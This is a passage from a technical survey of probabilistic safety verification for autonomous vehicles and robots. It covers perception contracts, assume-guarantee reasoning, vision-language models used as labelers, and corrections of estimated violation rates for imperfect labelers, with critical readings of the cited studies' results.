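| Time-based, largest distance | 2.479 m² | 20.0 cm | 198 hours | 94.7% |

All of these results verify that the car does not hit a wall with probability at least 0.95, under the model's assumptions. The best total area for Geng and colleagues' sets is only 0.5% smaller than the best time-based one, and the distance to the wall is about 1 cm greater, although they describe their sets as significantly smaller in both case studies. The differences are probably small because the car always starts in the same small area with the same throttle, so it reaches the corner at nearly the same step in every run.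 Time then predicts the errors almost as well as position does.

The state-based bounds held in about 97.5% of test runs, more than the required 95%. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the union bound over regions, which counts a run three times if it exceeds the bounds of three regions. They suggest making the bounds less conservative by optimizing them for all regions together, as the time-based method does for time steps.

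The controller makes the sets hard to compute. Whenever the estimated error could have either sign, the car might steer fully left or fully right, and the tool has to follow both possibilities, so the number of branches grows exponentially. Geng and colleagues therefore limit the number of branches. When a step exceeds the limit, they group similar branches and replace each group with one set that contains them all. This can only enlarge the sets, so the guarantee still holds. With a limit of 25 branches, the computation took 49 hours and the smallest distance to a wall was 9 cm. With 100 branches, it took 109 hours and the distance was 21 cm. Raising the limit to 500 tripled the computing time without improving the distance.

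The analysis assumes that its model of the car is exact, but the model ignores slipping. A real car whose tyres slide in the corner could leave the reachable sets even if every perception error stayed within its bound. Waite and colleagues list moving from simulation to a deployed system as future work.

### Changing the controller

Both versions of the method require the calibration runs to come from the same controller the engineer wants to verify, because otherwise the new run is not exchangeable with the recorded ones. Waite and colleagues plan to study data from a different controller, such as one that explores more widely.

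State-based bounds can fail when the controller changes, because each η_i bounds the largest error during a run's whole time in a region, and that error depends on how the car moves there. Suppose that near the corner each estimate has a 0.002 chance of being wrong by more than 0.3 m, independently of the others. A car that spends 10 steps there makes at least one such error in 2% of runs. A more cautious controller that takes 40 steps makes at least one in 7.7% of runs, so the 0.3 m bound no longer holds with a 2% failure allowance, even though perception has not changed.

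After such a change, the team can keep the old regions, since the guarantee holds for any regions chosen before calibration. But it has to record new runs with the new controller and recompute the bounds from them.

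## Assume-guarantee contracts for systems with a perception component

Parts of a vehicle other than the controller also change, and a team that retrains one network would rather not verify the brakes again. Assume-guarantee contracts divide the safety argument into separate claims about each component, so the team can replace the evidence for one claim and keep the rest. The contracts also make explicit which conditions the labeler must meet for the argument to hold.

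### How contracts combine

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G) of temporal formulas. The assumption A describes the conditions in which a component works, and the guarantee G describes what the component does under those conditions. A trace satisfies the contract if it satisfies A ⇒ G. For the delivery robot, the puddle detector's contract might assume that the corridor lights are on and guarantee that it reports every puddle from 2 m away. The controller's contract might assume such reports and guarantee that the robot never enters a puddle. Together, the two contracts imply that the robot stays out of puddles whenever the lights are on.

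Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, state the simplest rule for this kind of argument. They write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the claim that every system that contains component M and satisfies A also satisfies the property P. The rule is

from ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, conclude ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩.

Here M₁ is the controller and the vehicle, M₂ is the camera and the network, and M₁ ∥ M₂ is the two running together. "True" in place of an assumption means the claim has no assumption. Standard verification tools can check the first claim. The second claim concerns a large neural network and everything its camera might see, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to check formally.

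If a run satisfies the first contract with probability at least p₁ and the second with probability at least p₂, then by the union bound it satisfies both with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, whether or not the failures are independent. For a detector at 0.97 and a controller at 0.99, this bound is 0.96. For ten contracts at 0.99, it is only 0.90. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) gave an early theory of contracts that still combine in this modular way when some inputs are random.

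Both probabilities must refer to the same distribution of runs. A probability measured for the brakes on a dry test track cannot be combined with one measured for the camera on wet roads. A run that violates the assumption counts as satisfying the contract. If the contract assumes that the lights are on, but they are on in only 10% of runs, a detector that satisfies it with probability 0.97 could still fail in 30% of those runs.

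### A braking system with three distance sensors

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) applies these rules to an automatic emergency braking system that is simpler than the one with interval models. The car must always stay more than 5 m behind the car in front. ScenicProver is a tool built on Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes and simulating what happens in them.

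Three sensors measure the distance between the cars. The radar's manufacturer guarantees an error of at most 0.1 m if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide. The laser's manufacturer guarantees the same bound when there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a learned model, has no guarantee. The perception system outputs the median of the three readings.

The median of the three readings is within 0.1 m of the true distance whenever two of the readings are. If the radar and the laser are both that accurate and the camera's reading is above or below both of theirs, the median is one of their two readings. If the camera's reading lies between theirs, it is the median, and it is also within 0.1 m. The camera therefore needs no guarantee when both manufacturers' conditions hold, which is the case in 35% of the scenes.

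In the other scenes, the camera can affect the median. The simulated radar fails by reporting too large a distance, and the laser by reporting one that is too small. If only the radar fails, the median is the larger of the laser and camera readings, so a camera reading that is too high makes the median too high. If both fail, the median is usually the camera's reading.

In the case study, Vin and colleagues simulate the camera by adding a small Gaussian error to the true distance, instead of using a neural network. Such errors are much easier to handle than TaxiNet's, which are persistent and depend on conditions.

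### Proofs, tests and assumptions in one argument

ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract. An engineer can prove the contract in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The engineer can also test it in simulation, and the tool then computes a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound from the number of successes. Finally, the engineer can assume the contract with a stated probability and confidence, based on outside evidence such as a manufacturer's specification.

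The tool combines the results and prints an assurance case, a structured argument that lists each claim with its assumptions, its probability and the evidence for it. The main entries for the braking system are these:

| Claim | Evidence | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Radar error at most 0.1 m if the car in front is wide enough | Assumed | 100% |
| Laser error at most 0.1 m without rain or snow | Assumed | 100% |
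| The filter combines the readings by a given formula | Lean proof | 100% |
| Estimated distance within 0.1 m in all other conditions | Simulation | 93.34% |
| Speedometer exact | Assumed | 100% |
| Full braking command when the estimated distance is too short | Lean proof | 100% |
| Full braking slows the car by a fixed amount per step, or stops it | Assumed | 99% |
| The car stays more than 5 m behind | Lean proof that the claims above imply it | 94.59% |

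Readers can easily see that the argument depends on four assumptions and that the one about the brakes lowers the guaranteed probability by a full percentage point. The top-level claim has its own assumptions, including limits on both cars' speeds and on how hard the car in front may brake. A run that breaks these limits counts as a success even if it ends in a crash.

The *weak merge* joins the claims about perception in the two sets of conditions. From (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂), it forms a contract with the assumption "A₁ or A₂" and the guarantee "G₁ or G₂". Here A₁ says that both sensors are within their rated conditions, and A₂ says the opposite. Both guarantees are the same, an error of at most 0.1 m, so the merged contract requires accuracy in every scene. Its probability is at least

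p₁ · P(A₁) + p₂ · (1 − P(A₁)),

where p₁ is the bound for runs in which A₁ holds and p₂ the bound for the others. With p₁ = 1, P(A₁) = 0.34 (the share in the test sample) and p₂ = 0.9334, this gives about 0.956. If the two guarantees differed, the merged contract would deliver only one or the other, which is often too little to build on.

In practice, the tool does not need P(A₁). It draws a random scene and checks the weather and the width of the car in front. If both are within the rated conditions, it counts the scene as a success without simulating it. Otherwise, it runs the simulation. This saves time only if the start of a run determines whether the conditions hold throughout, so it would not work if rain began halfway.

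Vin and colleagues assume that all the evidence is independent, so they multiply the confidences. Two results at 99.9% confidence give a combined confidence of 99.8%. The assumption makes little difference, since the union bound also gives 99.8% without requiring independence.

Vin and colleagues wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took significant time. For a second case study, Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the theorem statements and Lean checks the proofs, which rules out faulty proofs but not correct proofs of the wrong statement. The published assurance case gives the median filter's formula as min(max(x₁, x₂), max(x₁, x₂), max(x₂, x₃)), but the second term should be max(x₁, x₃). For readings of 10, 30 and 10 m, the printed formula gives 30 m, while the median is 10 m. The result for rated conditions still holds if the camera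 supplies the first or third reading.

### Contracts against testing throughout

In the second case study, a simulated drone flies along a wall in wind. It must stay at least 1 m from the wall and the floor, and approach either surface when it is too far away. A median filter combines satellite positioning, a camera-based position estimate and its own previous output. Both sensors are assumed to be accurate when satellite reception is good and the wind is light, so the median is accurate too. A further assumption limits how far the wind can push the drone off its commanded motion. All these conditions hold in 53% of scenes.

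Vin and colleagues gave each analysis eight hours of simulation.

| | Car, tested throughout | Car, with contracts | Drone, tested throughout | Drone, with contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 3,594 | 3,643 | 1,752 | 1,738 |
| Scenes counted without simulation | 0 | 1,876 | 0 | 1,980 |
| Failures | 220 | 197 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower bound for the whole system | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.61% | 99.81% |
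| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

In the drone example, neither analysis found a failure, and the extra scenes cut the bound on the failure probability from 0.39% to 0.19%. However, the 0.19% bound depends on assumptions that the first does not need. If the sensors or the drone's motion did not meet their guarantees, and this caused a violation in 0.4% of the rated scenes, the true probability of success could be as low as 99.60%, below what plain testing had already established.

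The car result is harder to accept. Vin and colleagues stress that contracts give a better bound after 15 minutes than testing alone gives after eight hours. But a proof that perception is accurate in 35% of scenes can only save simulation time, not change how often perception fails. The measured failure rate was 6.1% in the first analysis, whereas the second implies 3.6% over all scenes (197 of 5,519). If the simulated radar and laser kept their guarantees, the rate in the first analysis should also have been about 3.6%. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

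Either the two analyses differed in some other way, or the simulated sensors sometimes break their guarantees in rated conditions. If the sensors do break them, the second analysis counts failing runs as successes. Only 0.49 of the 3.04 percentage points gained come from the narrower confidence interval, which is the benefit the method should provide. The other 2.55 come from the lower failure rate.

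The car's baseline tests whether the estimated distance stays within 0.1 m, rather than testing complete braking runs, and then adds the same proofs and assumptions as the other analysis. A run with a single error of 0.2 m therefore counts as a failure even if the car stops in time. A test that recorded only the distance between the cars might well give a higher bound than either figure in the table.

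### Deriving the error bound from the safety proof

Vin and colleagues simply set the braking system's error bound at 0.1 m. In a perception contract, as Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois use the term, the bound comes from the safety proof. For example, the line-following robot from the previous section starts within 1 m of the line and corrects half of its estimated offset at each step. If its estimates are wrong by at most η, it is within 0.5 + η/2 m of the line after one step. To stay within 0.7 m from then on, it needs η ≤ 0.4 m, so the contract requires perception errors of at most 0.4 m, whatever network the robot uses.

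An early version, from 2022, is by Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. A simulated electric car uses a network called LaneNet to estimate its distance from the lane centre and its heading relative to the lane. The safety proof relies on an invariant, a condition that every step preserves. In this case, the car's tracking error, which combines distance and heading, must never increase. The method has three steps:

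1. Divide the car's possible positions and headings into cells.
2. In each cell, fit a linear function Az* + b that predicts the network's estimate from the true value z*. This captures any systematic bias.
3. Find the estimate closest to Az* + b that would make the controller increase the tracking error, and set the radius r just below that distance. The contract for the cell is then ‖z − (Az* + b)‖ ≤ r.

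Hsieh and colleagues then measured how many of the network's estimates fell within the radius. In some cells more than 90% did, but near the lane centre very few did. A car exactly on the centre line has zero tracking error, so almost any wrong estimate will increase the error. The radius therefore shrinks towards zero near the line, and no network could keep its estimates within it. The car is in no danger there, so the problem is that the invariant is stricter than safety requires.

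Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, relax the invariant so that the tracking error V may vary freely below a threshold ρ:

V(next step) ≤ max(V(now), ρ).

They divided the lane into 40 regions. With ρ = 0, there were 22 regions in which every training image led to a command that preserved the invariant. With ρ = 1, there were 30.

These contracts can also have more complicated shapes than a ball. A contract is any set of pairs (true value, estimate) for which acting on the estimate preserves the invariant. A learning program builds a decision tree that includes all the acceptable training pairs, and a solver searches for a pair that satisfies the tree but breaks the invariant. The program uses each such counterexample to build the next tree. For speeds between 2.5 and 3 m/s, with ρ = 1, the program found a contract for all 40 regions.

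One of these contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre and heading back towards it. As long as the combined error in distance and heading is small, the contract only requires the heading error to be below 0.132 radians (about 7.6°) in the direction that would steer the car away from the centre. It sets no such limit in the other direction, whereas a single error bound would have treated both directions alike.

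On data from 800 new simulated runs, the contracts for the 30 safe regions correctly classified 99.9% of estimates as preserving or breaking the relaxed invariant. But the contracts do not prevent bad estimates. In the other 10 regions, some training images already break the contract, and Astorga and colleagues describe both systems they studied as "evidently not safe" with their current networks. The car often drives off the road when it is at the edge and the camera faces away from the lane.

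### Generating the assumption for a taxiing aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues obtain the condition on perception without looking at the network or at any images. They apply the method to TaxiNet, the taxiing network from the confusion-matrix analysis, here with three bands of position and three of heading. With perfect estimates, the model never reaches an error state. They then allow the estimates to be anything at all and compute the *weakest assumption*, which a perception system satisfies exactly when the aircraft is safe with it. The algorithm works on finite-state machines:

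1. Combine the models of the controller and the aircraft, and mark every state in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far.
2. Work backwards from these states. If only a move of the aircraft, and no estimate, separates a state from failure, mark it as a failure too. This traces each failure back to the last estimate that could have prevented it.
3. Make the machine deterministic. If one sequence of labels could lead either to failure or to safety, count it as failure.
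4. Leave unrestricted any sequence that the controller and aircraft never produce, then delete the failure state. The remaining machine is the assumption.

The resulting assumption has far fewer states than the combined model. For three position bands, it has 7 states, compared with 99 in the combined model. For 101 bands, it has 301, compared with 92,709, and the computation takes 82 seconds.

A second algorithm turns the assumption into requirements on single images. If the network met all of them, the aircraft would be safe. For example, if the aircraft is in the right-hand band and heading right, the controller has to turn left. Three of the nine possible estimates lead to that command, so any of the three is acceptable. By the error rates in the paper's model, TaxiNet gives exactly the right estimate in this state only 31% of the time but an acceptable one 74% of the time. In the mirror-image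 state on the left, it gives an acceptable estimate 97% of the time. To make the aircraft safer, a developer would therefore work on images taken while it is heading right, and could ignore many errors elsewhere.

TaxiNet does not meet them, so Păsăreanu and colleagues use the assumption as a run-time monitor that aborts the run when a sequence of estimates violates it. They confirmed with the model checker PRISM that the monitored model never reaches an error state. However, the probability of an abort tends to 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. At the same error rates, the monitor aborts about 8% of runs by the second estimate.

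The monitor can detect when the aircraft is in danger using only the estimates, because the model has a known starting point and no randomness in the aircraft's motion. The estimates determine the commands, which determine the true position. The seven states of the assumption are the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. In such a model, the aircraft could taxi without a camera. With wind or an uncertain starting position, the same estimates could come from several true positions, and the third step of the algorithm would make the monitor stricter, perhaps too strict to allow any movement.

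### When the network does not meet the contract

In each of these methods, the proof covers the controller and the vehicle, but the claim about perception remains an assumption. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) state in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that such contracts document assumptions and are not formal guarantees by themselves. They recommend that a perception component report "unknown" when its conditions do not hold, so that the rest of the system can respond. This helps only to the extent that the component can detect whether those conditions hold.

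A contract can also work in the opposite direction, from the estimate to the true value. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learn a set around each estimate that contains the true value with high probability. In their experiments, a quadcopter landed safely on a pad when its controller used these sets, but not when it didn't. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) computes which true states a contract allows for a given estimate, as a step towards correcting the estimate.

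Another response is to exclude from the guarantee the conditions in which the network is too inaccurate. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) studies an aircraft that lands by camera from 2.3 km out, under varying daylight and sun angle. Its algorithm learns an error bound from images and uses it to compute reachable sets. If a set extends outside the safe approach corridor, the algorithm splits the starting positions, removes the lighting conditions with the largest errors and tries again. The proof succeeded after 12 rounds. The algorithm excluded dim light, as expected, but also a range of normal light in which sun glare hid the runway markings. The aircraft left the corridor in 8 of 10 simulated landings under excluded conditions. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji et al., 2025) extends the approach from staying within limits to converging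 on a target path.

The proof assumes that every estimate respects the learned bound, but the algorithm's target was only 90%, and 92.4% of the sampled estimates met the bound. In 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates met it. If the violations were independent, a landing with 1,000 estimates would have about a one-in-a-million chance of containing none, so the theorem would apply to almost no landings. All 30 landings were safe, which supports a failure probability below about 10% at 95% confidence, but that figure is based only on the landing outcomes and not on the contract. For a drone that flies through gates, the target share of estimates within the bound was only 70%.

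Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the share of conforming images as a probability of safety, because the test images may not be distributed like those the vehicle will see. Also, the landing example shows that a run needs all its estimates to conform. Conformal prediction can give a probability for the whole run if a team calibrates on the largest error in each complete run. Suppose this shows that the line-following robot's estimates stay within 0.3 m throughout a run with probability 0.95. The contract allows errors of up to 0.4 m, so the robot stays within its limits with probability at least 0.95. If the calibrated bound is 0.5 m, the contract fails, and the team has to improve the network, change the controller or relax the requirement.

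## Vision-language models as labelers

Testing a perception contract takes labelled data, and so does training a labeler for each new proposition. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, removes the need to train a labeler for each new proposition. An engineer describes the proposition in words and asks the model whether it holds in each image. The engineer still needs labelled images or runs to measure how often the answers are wrong.

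### An early test with GPT-4o

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, as a labeler in Traffic Light, the task in which a car must not run a red light. They drew the grid world as a colour image with a red triangle in it and asked GPT-4o for a one-word answer naming the colour of the cell containing the triangle. The model had no training on the task.

They gave the resulting labels to the Naive and IBU trackers and ran both on their 100 test episodes of random behaviour. For comparison, they ran the same trackers with a labeler trained on true labels and with a neural network with random weights. They scored each tracker by the average logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true state of the reward machine. They treated any probability below 0.01 as 0.01, because a single mistake by Naive would otherwise have made its score minus infinity. GPT-4o did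 nearly as well as the trained labeler and much better than the random network.

Naming a flat colour in a clean drawing is easy. GPT-4o's score also does not separate missed red lights from other errors. The image of a reversing car does not show the light's colour, so no labeler could read it from that image. Li and colleagues did not train an agent on GPT-4o's labels, so the test does not show how such an agent would drive.

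### From confidences to a probability

A one-word answer does not show how sure the model is. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin built several systems that also use the model's confidence. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding* (Choi, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, which mostly uses object detectors to search long videos for scenes that match a temporal formula, such as "a school-zone sign and children are visible until the sign is gone". *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification* (Sharan, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model, InternVL2-8B, to check whether a generated video follows its prompt. The model receives three frames at a time and must answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a proposition is present. The confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its answer.

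Both systems then adjust the confidences. Choi and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve that converts a detector's confidence ŷ into its measured accuracy:

z(ŷ) = 1 / (1 + e^{−k(ŷ − ŷ₀)}).

They also set two thresholds. A confidence below the lower one becomes 0, and a confidence above the upper one becomes 1.

The next step is to build a Markov chain with 2ⁿ possible states per frame, one for each combination of true and false values of the n propositions. The probability of moving into a state is the product of the confidence c_i for each true proposition and 1 − c_i for each false one. Sharan and colleagues give an example in which "cyclist turns" has confidence 0.8 and "cyclist avoids obstacle" has 0.9. If the other propositions are certain, the state in which both hold has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The model checker STORM then computes the probability that the chain satisfies the formula.

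A recorded video either satisfies the formula or does not, so this probability measures uncertainty about the video's labels. The probabilities in the earlier sections measure the share of runs that succeed.

### What the experiments measured

Choi and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well their system finds the right frames. The table shows the results for "A until B" with four detectors.

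| Detector | Waymo driving videos | NuScenes driving videos |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| YOLOv8x | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.83 | 0.64 |

Every row uses the same temporal reasoning, so the differences come from the labeler. With a good detector, the system outperformed GPT-4, which reasoned over lists of detected objects, by 9–15%, and its performance stayed steady for videos of up to 40 minutes. The system labels one frame at a time, so it cannot recognise events such as a man falling from a horse.

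Sharan and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings of 640 generated videos and found correlations ranging from 0.48 to 0.62 across the four video generators. On a set of real videos, the average score was 0.82 with matching captions and 0.30 with mismatched ones. The last scoring step converts each probability according to its rank among those of many other videos, so the scores are not probabilities of satisfaction.

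The score also depends on which model the system uses and how many frames it processes at once. For videos from the generator Gen-3, the average score was 0.86 when InternVL2-8B processed one frame at a time and 0.61 when it processed three. Replacing InternVL2-8B with LLaMa-3.2, still with one frame at a time, raised the average to 0.92 but lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.29 to 0.15. Sharan and colleagues explain that LLaMa-3.2 remained overconfident even after calibration.

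### What the calibration covers

For their calibration, Sharan and colleagues used 40,000 pairs of photographs and captions. They took the matching pairs from the COCO dataset and made the mismatched pairs by giving photographs the captions of other photographs. They chose the confidence threshold that classified the most pairs correctly.

A threshold can separate matches from mismatches well even if propositions with confidence 0.9 do not hold 90% of the time. Random captions are also easy to reject, such as a caption about a kitchen for a photograph of a beach, but "the cyclist signals" and "the cyclist turns" can both look plausible for the same frame.

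As with the room labels in a semantic map, the right confidence also depends on how common the proposition is. Half of the calibration pairs might match, while the proposition holds in only one video frame in 100. A confidence of 0.9 that was correct for the pairs would then correspond to a probability of only 0.08 for a frame. A system that enters 0.9 into the chain would greatly overstate the chance of a rare event.

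### Are frame errors independent?

The chain's transition probabilities depend only on the new frame's confidences, not on the previous frame's state, so the chain treats uncertainty about each frame as independent of uncertainty about the others.

Treating errors as independent across frames is reasonable for some of Choi and colleagues' test videos, which they made by joining unrelated photographs, but not for real video. Suppose a car is visible for one second, and glare lowers the detector's confidence to 0.9 in every frame. The chain gives "always car" a probability of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 at 10 frames per second and 0.04 at 30. But if the glare makes the detector either right in every frame or wrong in every frame, the probability is 0.9 at any frame rate. The chain can also overestimate the probability of "eventually". With a confidence of 0.1 in each of 30 frames, it gives "eventually car"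 a probability of 0.96, the same kind of error as with the mining robot's repeated digs.

If Choi and colleagues' thresholds turn 0.9 into 1 and 0.1 into 0, the results no longer depend on the number of frames. But a confident mistake then counts as a certainty, and one frame wrongly set to 0 makes the probability of "always car" zero.

In *LogSTOP*, Khare, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) also score a formula with a product of confidences. The score equals the logarithm of a probability only if the events are independent over time and the confidences are true probabilities, which they acknowledge is "rarely true" of real sequences. In their example, a video with confidence 0.9 in each of six frames passes the usual threshold of 0.5 for "always car", because 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. With a seventh frame at the same confidence, the product falls to 0.48 and the video fails.

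They therefore lower the threshold for longer videos. For "always car" over seven frames, the threshold is 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008, the score when the detector reports 0.5 for every frame. They also average confidences over short windows. On 7,468 video samples, this method had a balanced accuracy of 0.79 (the average of its accuracy on matching and non-matching videos), at least 16% better than Choi and colleagues' system and two video-language models. When they replaced the product with STL robustness, which takes the lowest score, accuracy fell only to 0.77, so a score can sort videos well without being a valid probability.

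Later systems from the Austin group keep the Markov chain. *We'll Fix it in Post* (2025) uses the computed probability to guide repairs to generated videos, and *NeuS-QA* (2025) uses it to find the part of a long video that answers a question. *RT-NeuS* (Liang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) makes the question-answering system up to 13 times faster by sending fewer frames to the vision-language model. A skipped frame gets the same confidences as the preceding key frame if the two look alike. If a quick filter finds the skipped frame irrelevant to the question, all its propositions get a confidence of zero.

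Frames that share a copied confidence are completely dependent on each other. If 20 frames copy a confidence of 0.9 and the chain multiplies all 21 values, a single answer from the model reduces the probability of "always" to 0.11. The zeros are riskier for a "never" requirement because they erase any violation in a filtered frame, and Liang and colleagues note that later steps cannot recover such a frame. They describe their system as preserving "formal guarantees". The model checker guarantees a correct calculation for the chain it receives, but nothing guarantees that the chain matches the video.

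F1 scores and correlations with human ratings do not show whether the system's probabilities are accurate. One test would be to collect many labelled videos for which the system computes a probability near 0.9 and check whether about 90% of them satisfy the formula.

Conformal prediction avoids the independence assumption. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, train a monitor to estimate from images the robustness of a fixed list of simple temporal formulas about the past. Larger formulas combine these values without enlarging their errors, so one calibration covers every formula built from the list, with no union bound. The guaranteed coverage held on real driving data from Waymo. A simpler version that predicts only the current values and reconstructs the history is easier to train but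 becomes more conservative over long horizons.

### Correcting a violation rate

If the aim is to estimate how often a system violates its specification, an engineer can ignore the confidences and measure the labeler's error rates on complete runs. Here sensitivity is the share of violating runs that the labeler flags, and specificity is the share of clean runs that it does not flag. Then

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity),

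and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since 1978, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. The table gives the estimated true rate when the labeler flags 7% of runs.

| Specificity | Sensitivity 0.80 | Sensitivity 0.90 | Sensitivity 1.00 |
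|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7.6% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| 0.97 | 5.2% | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.95 | 2.7% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| 0.93 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.92 | Below zero | Below zero | Below zero |

At a sensitivity of 0.90, lowering the specificity from 0.95 to 0.93 reduces the estimated number of violations from about 24 per 1,000 runs to zero. Specificity has such a large effect because most runs are clean. At a specificity of 0.95, the 976 or so clean runs produce about 49 false flags, while the 24 violating runs produce about 21 correct ones. A negative estimate means that the error rates cannot be right for these runs, or that the sample is too small.

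The specificity is itself an estimate. If it comes from 100 clean runs with 5 false flags, its exact 95% confidence interval extends from 0.89 to 0.98, and the estimated true rate from zero to about 6%. Edwards and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as the sum of three terms, one for each estimated quantity:

[q(1 − q)/n + π²·Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

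Here q is the observed rate among n runs, π is the corrected rate, Se is the sensitivity measured on m violating runs, and Sp is the specificity measured on r clean runs. With n = 1,000 and m = r = 100, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate of 2.4%. Labelling ten times as many runs with the same model reduces the standard error only to 2.5 points, while measuring the specificity on 2,000 clean runs instead of 100 reduces it to 1.1 points.

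A single false positive can change the corrected rate substantially, as in Edwards and colleagues' example. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. The test's specificity was estimated from 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Without that one false positive, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%.

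In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) criticise the usual form of the correction because it treats the error rates as known and often gives negative estimates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) addresses both problems for an AI classifier with a specificity of 91/94. It replaces negative estimates with zero and computes confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the error rates along with the data. An estimate of zero still needs such an interval, because the true rate may be higher. With a specificity of 0.93 measured on 100 clean runs, the estimate in the example above is zero, but a true rate of 5% remains plausible.

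*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction when language models grade other models' answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. In a test on biology questions, this quantity was 0.38 when one judge graded answers from Qwen 2.5, but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models can make the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence. A team that compares two robots with one labeler should therefore measure the labeler's error rates separately on each robot's runs.

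Per-frame error rates cannot replace per-run error rates. A labeler that raises a false alarm in one clean frame in 1,000 has a specificity for "never" over 200 frames of 0.82 if the errors are independent, and 0.999 if they fill entire runs. If 7% of runs are flagged, a specificity of 0.82 is impossible, while 0.999 gives a true violation rate of about 7.7%.

Checking every flagged run by hand removes the dependence on specificity. In the example, people would review 70 runs and confirm about 21 violations. Dividing by the sensitivity of 0.90 gives about 24 violations per 1,000 runs. Only the sensitivity still has to be estimated, but that requires enough violating runs, which are hard to collect for a system that rarely fails.

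### What is still missing

Zheng and colleagues argue in their research agenda that foundation models (large general-purpose models, including vision-language models) should assist a system's designers and components but should not be treated as trusted authorities. Good benchmark results for one model do not show that the whole system behaves correctly, because information about uncertainty can be lost wherever one component passes its output to another.

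They want a perception component to report a label such as "pedestrian" along with the evidence for it, where and when it applies, how uncertain it is, and the conditions under which it is reliable. Sharan and colleagues' prompt allows only "Yes" or "No", so the model cannot report, for example, that a truck is blocking its view.

Zheng and colleagues also list other gaps, including writing correct specifications, checking that symbolic descriptions match the physical world, and combining different kinds of evidence. The first already affects video checking, because language models write Sharan and colleagues' formulas and the probability of satisfaction does not include the chance that a formula is wrong. Their paper and Choi and colleagues' paper both describe "A until B" as requiring B to stay true forever once it occurs, which standard LTL does not require. A user who relies on that description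 could accept a video in which B holds for only a single frame.

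## What remains of a guarantee when the environment or the policy changes

A team measures a labeler's errors in one environment, under one policy and against one set of reference labels. Later the robot may work in different weather or with a retrained policy, and the reference labels may have been wrong from the start. Any of these can make the published probability false, even if the labeler has not changed.

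### Three nested quantities

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, by Jordan Peper, Yan Miao, Sayan Mitra and Ivan Ruchkin, asks whether a guarantee from one environment holds in another. Its interval model (IMDP) resembles the one for emergency braking. For each region of the state space, it gives a range of probabilities for every estimate that the perception system might output. The argument uses three quantities:

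- 1 − α is the confidence that the interval model contains the original system, so that every true probability lies in its interval.
- β is an upper bound on the probability that a system inside the model violates the formula. A model checker computes it.
- 1 − γ is the probability, given data from the new environment, that the system there still lies within the old model.

In the original environment, the formula holds with probability at least 1 − β, at confidence 1 − α. In the new environment, the same probability bound holds at confidence 1 − γ. The bound carries over because any system inside the model satisfies the formula with at least that probability, wherever it operates.

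The guarantee for the new environment therefore doesn't depend on whether the model contained the original system, and α only sets the width of the intervals. A smaller α widens them, so the new system fits inside more easily but the formula is harder to prove.

The outer probability 1 − α is a frequency over repeated data collection, while the outer probability 1 − γ is a degree of belief based on one set of data. The paper's theorem for the new environment states the outer probability as a probability over validation data, but its proof uses the degree of belief.

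### Updating the belief with new runs

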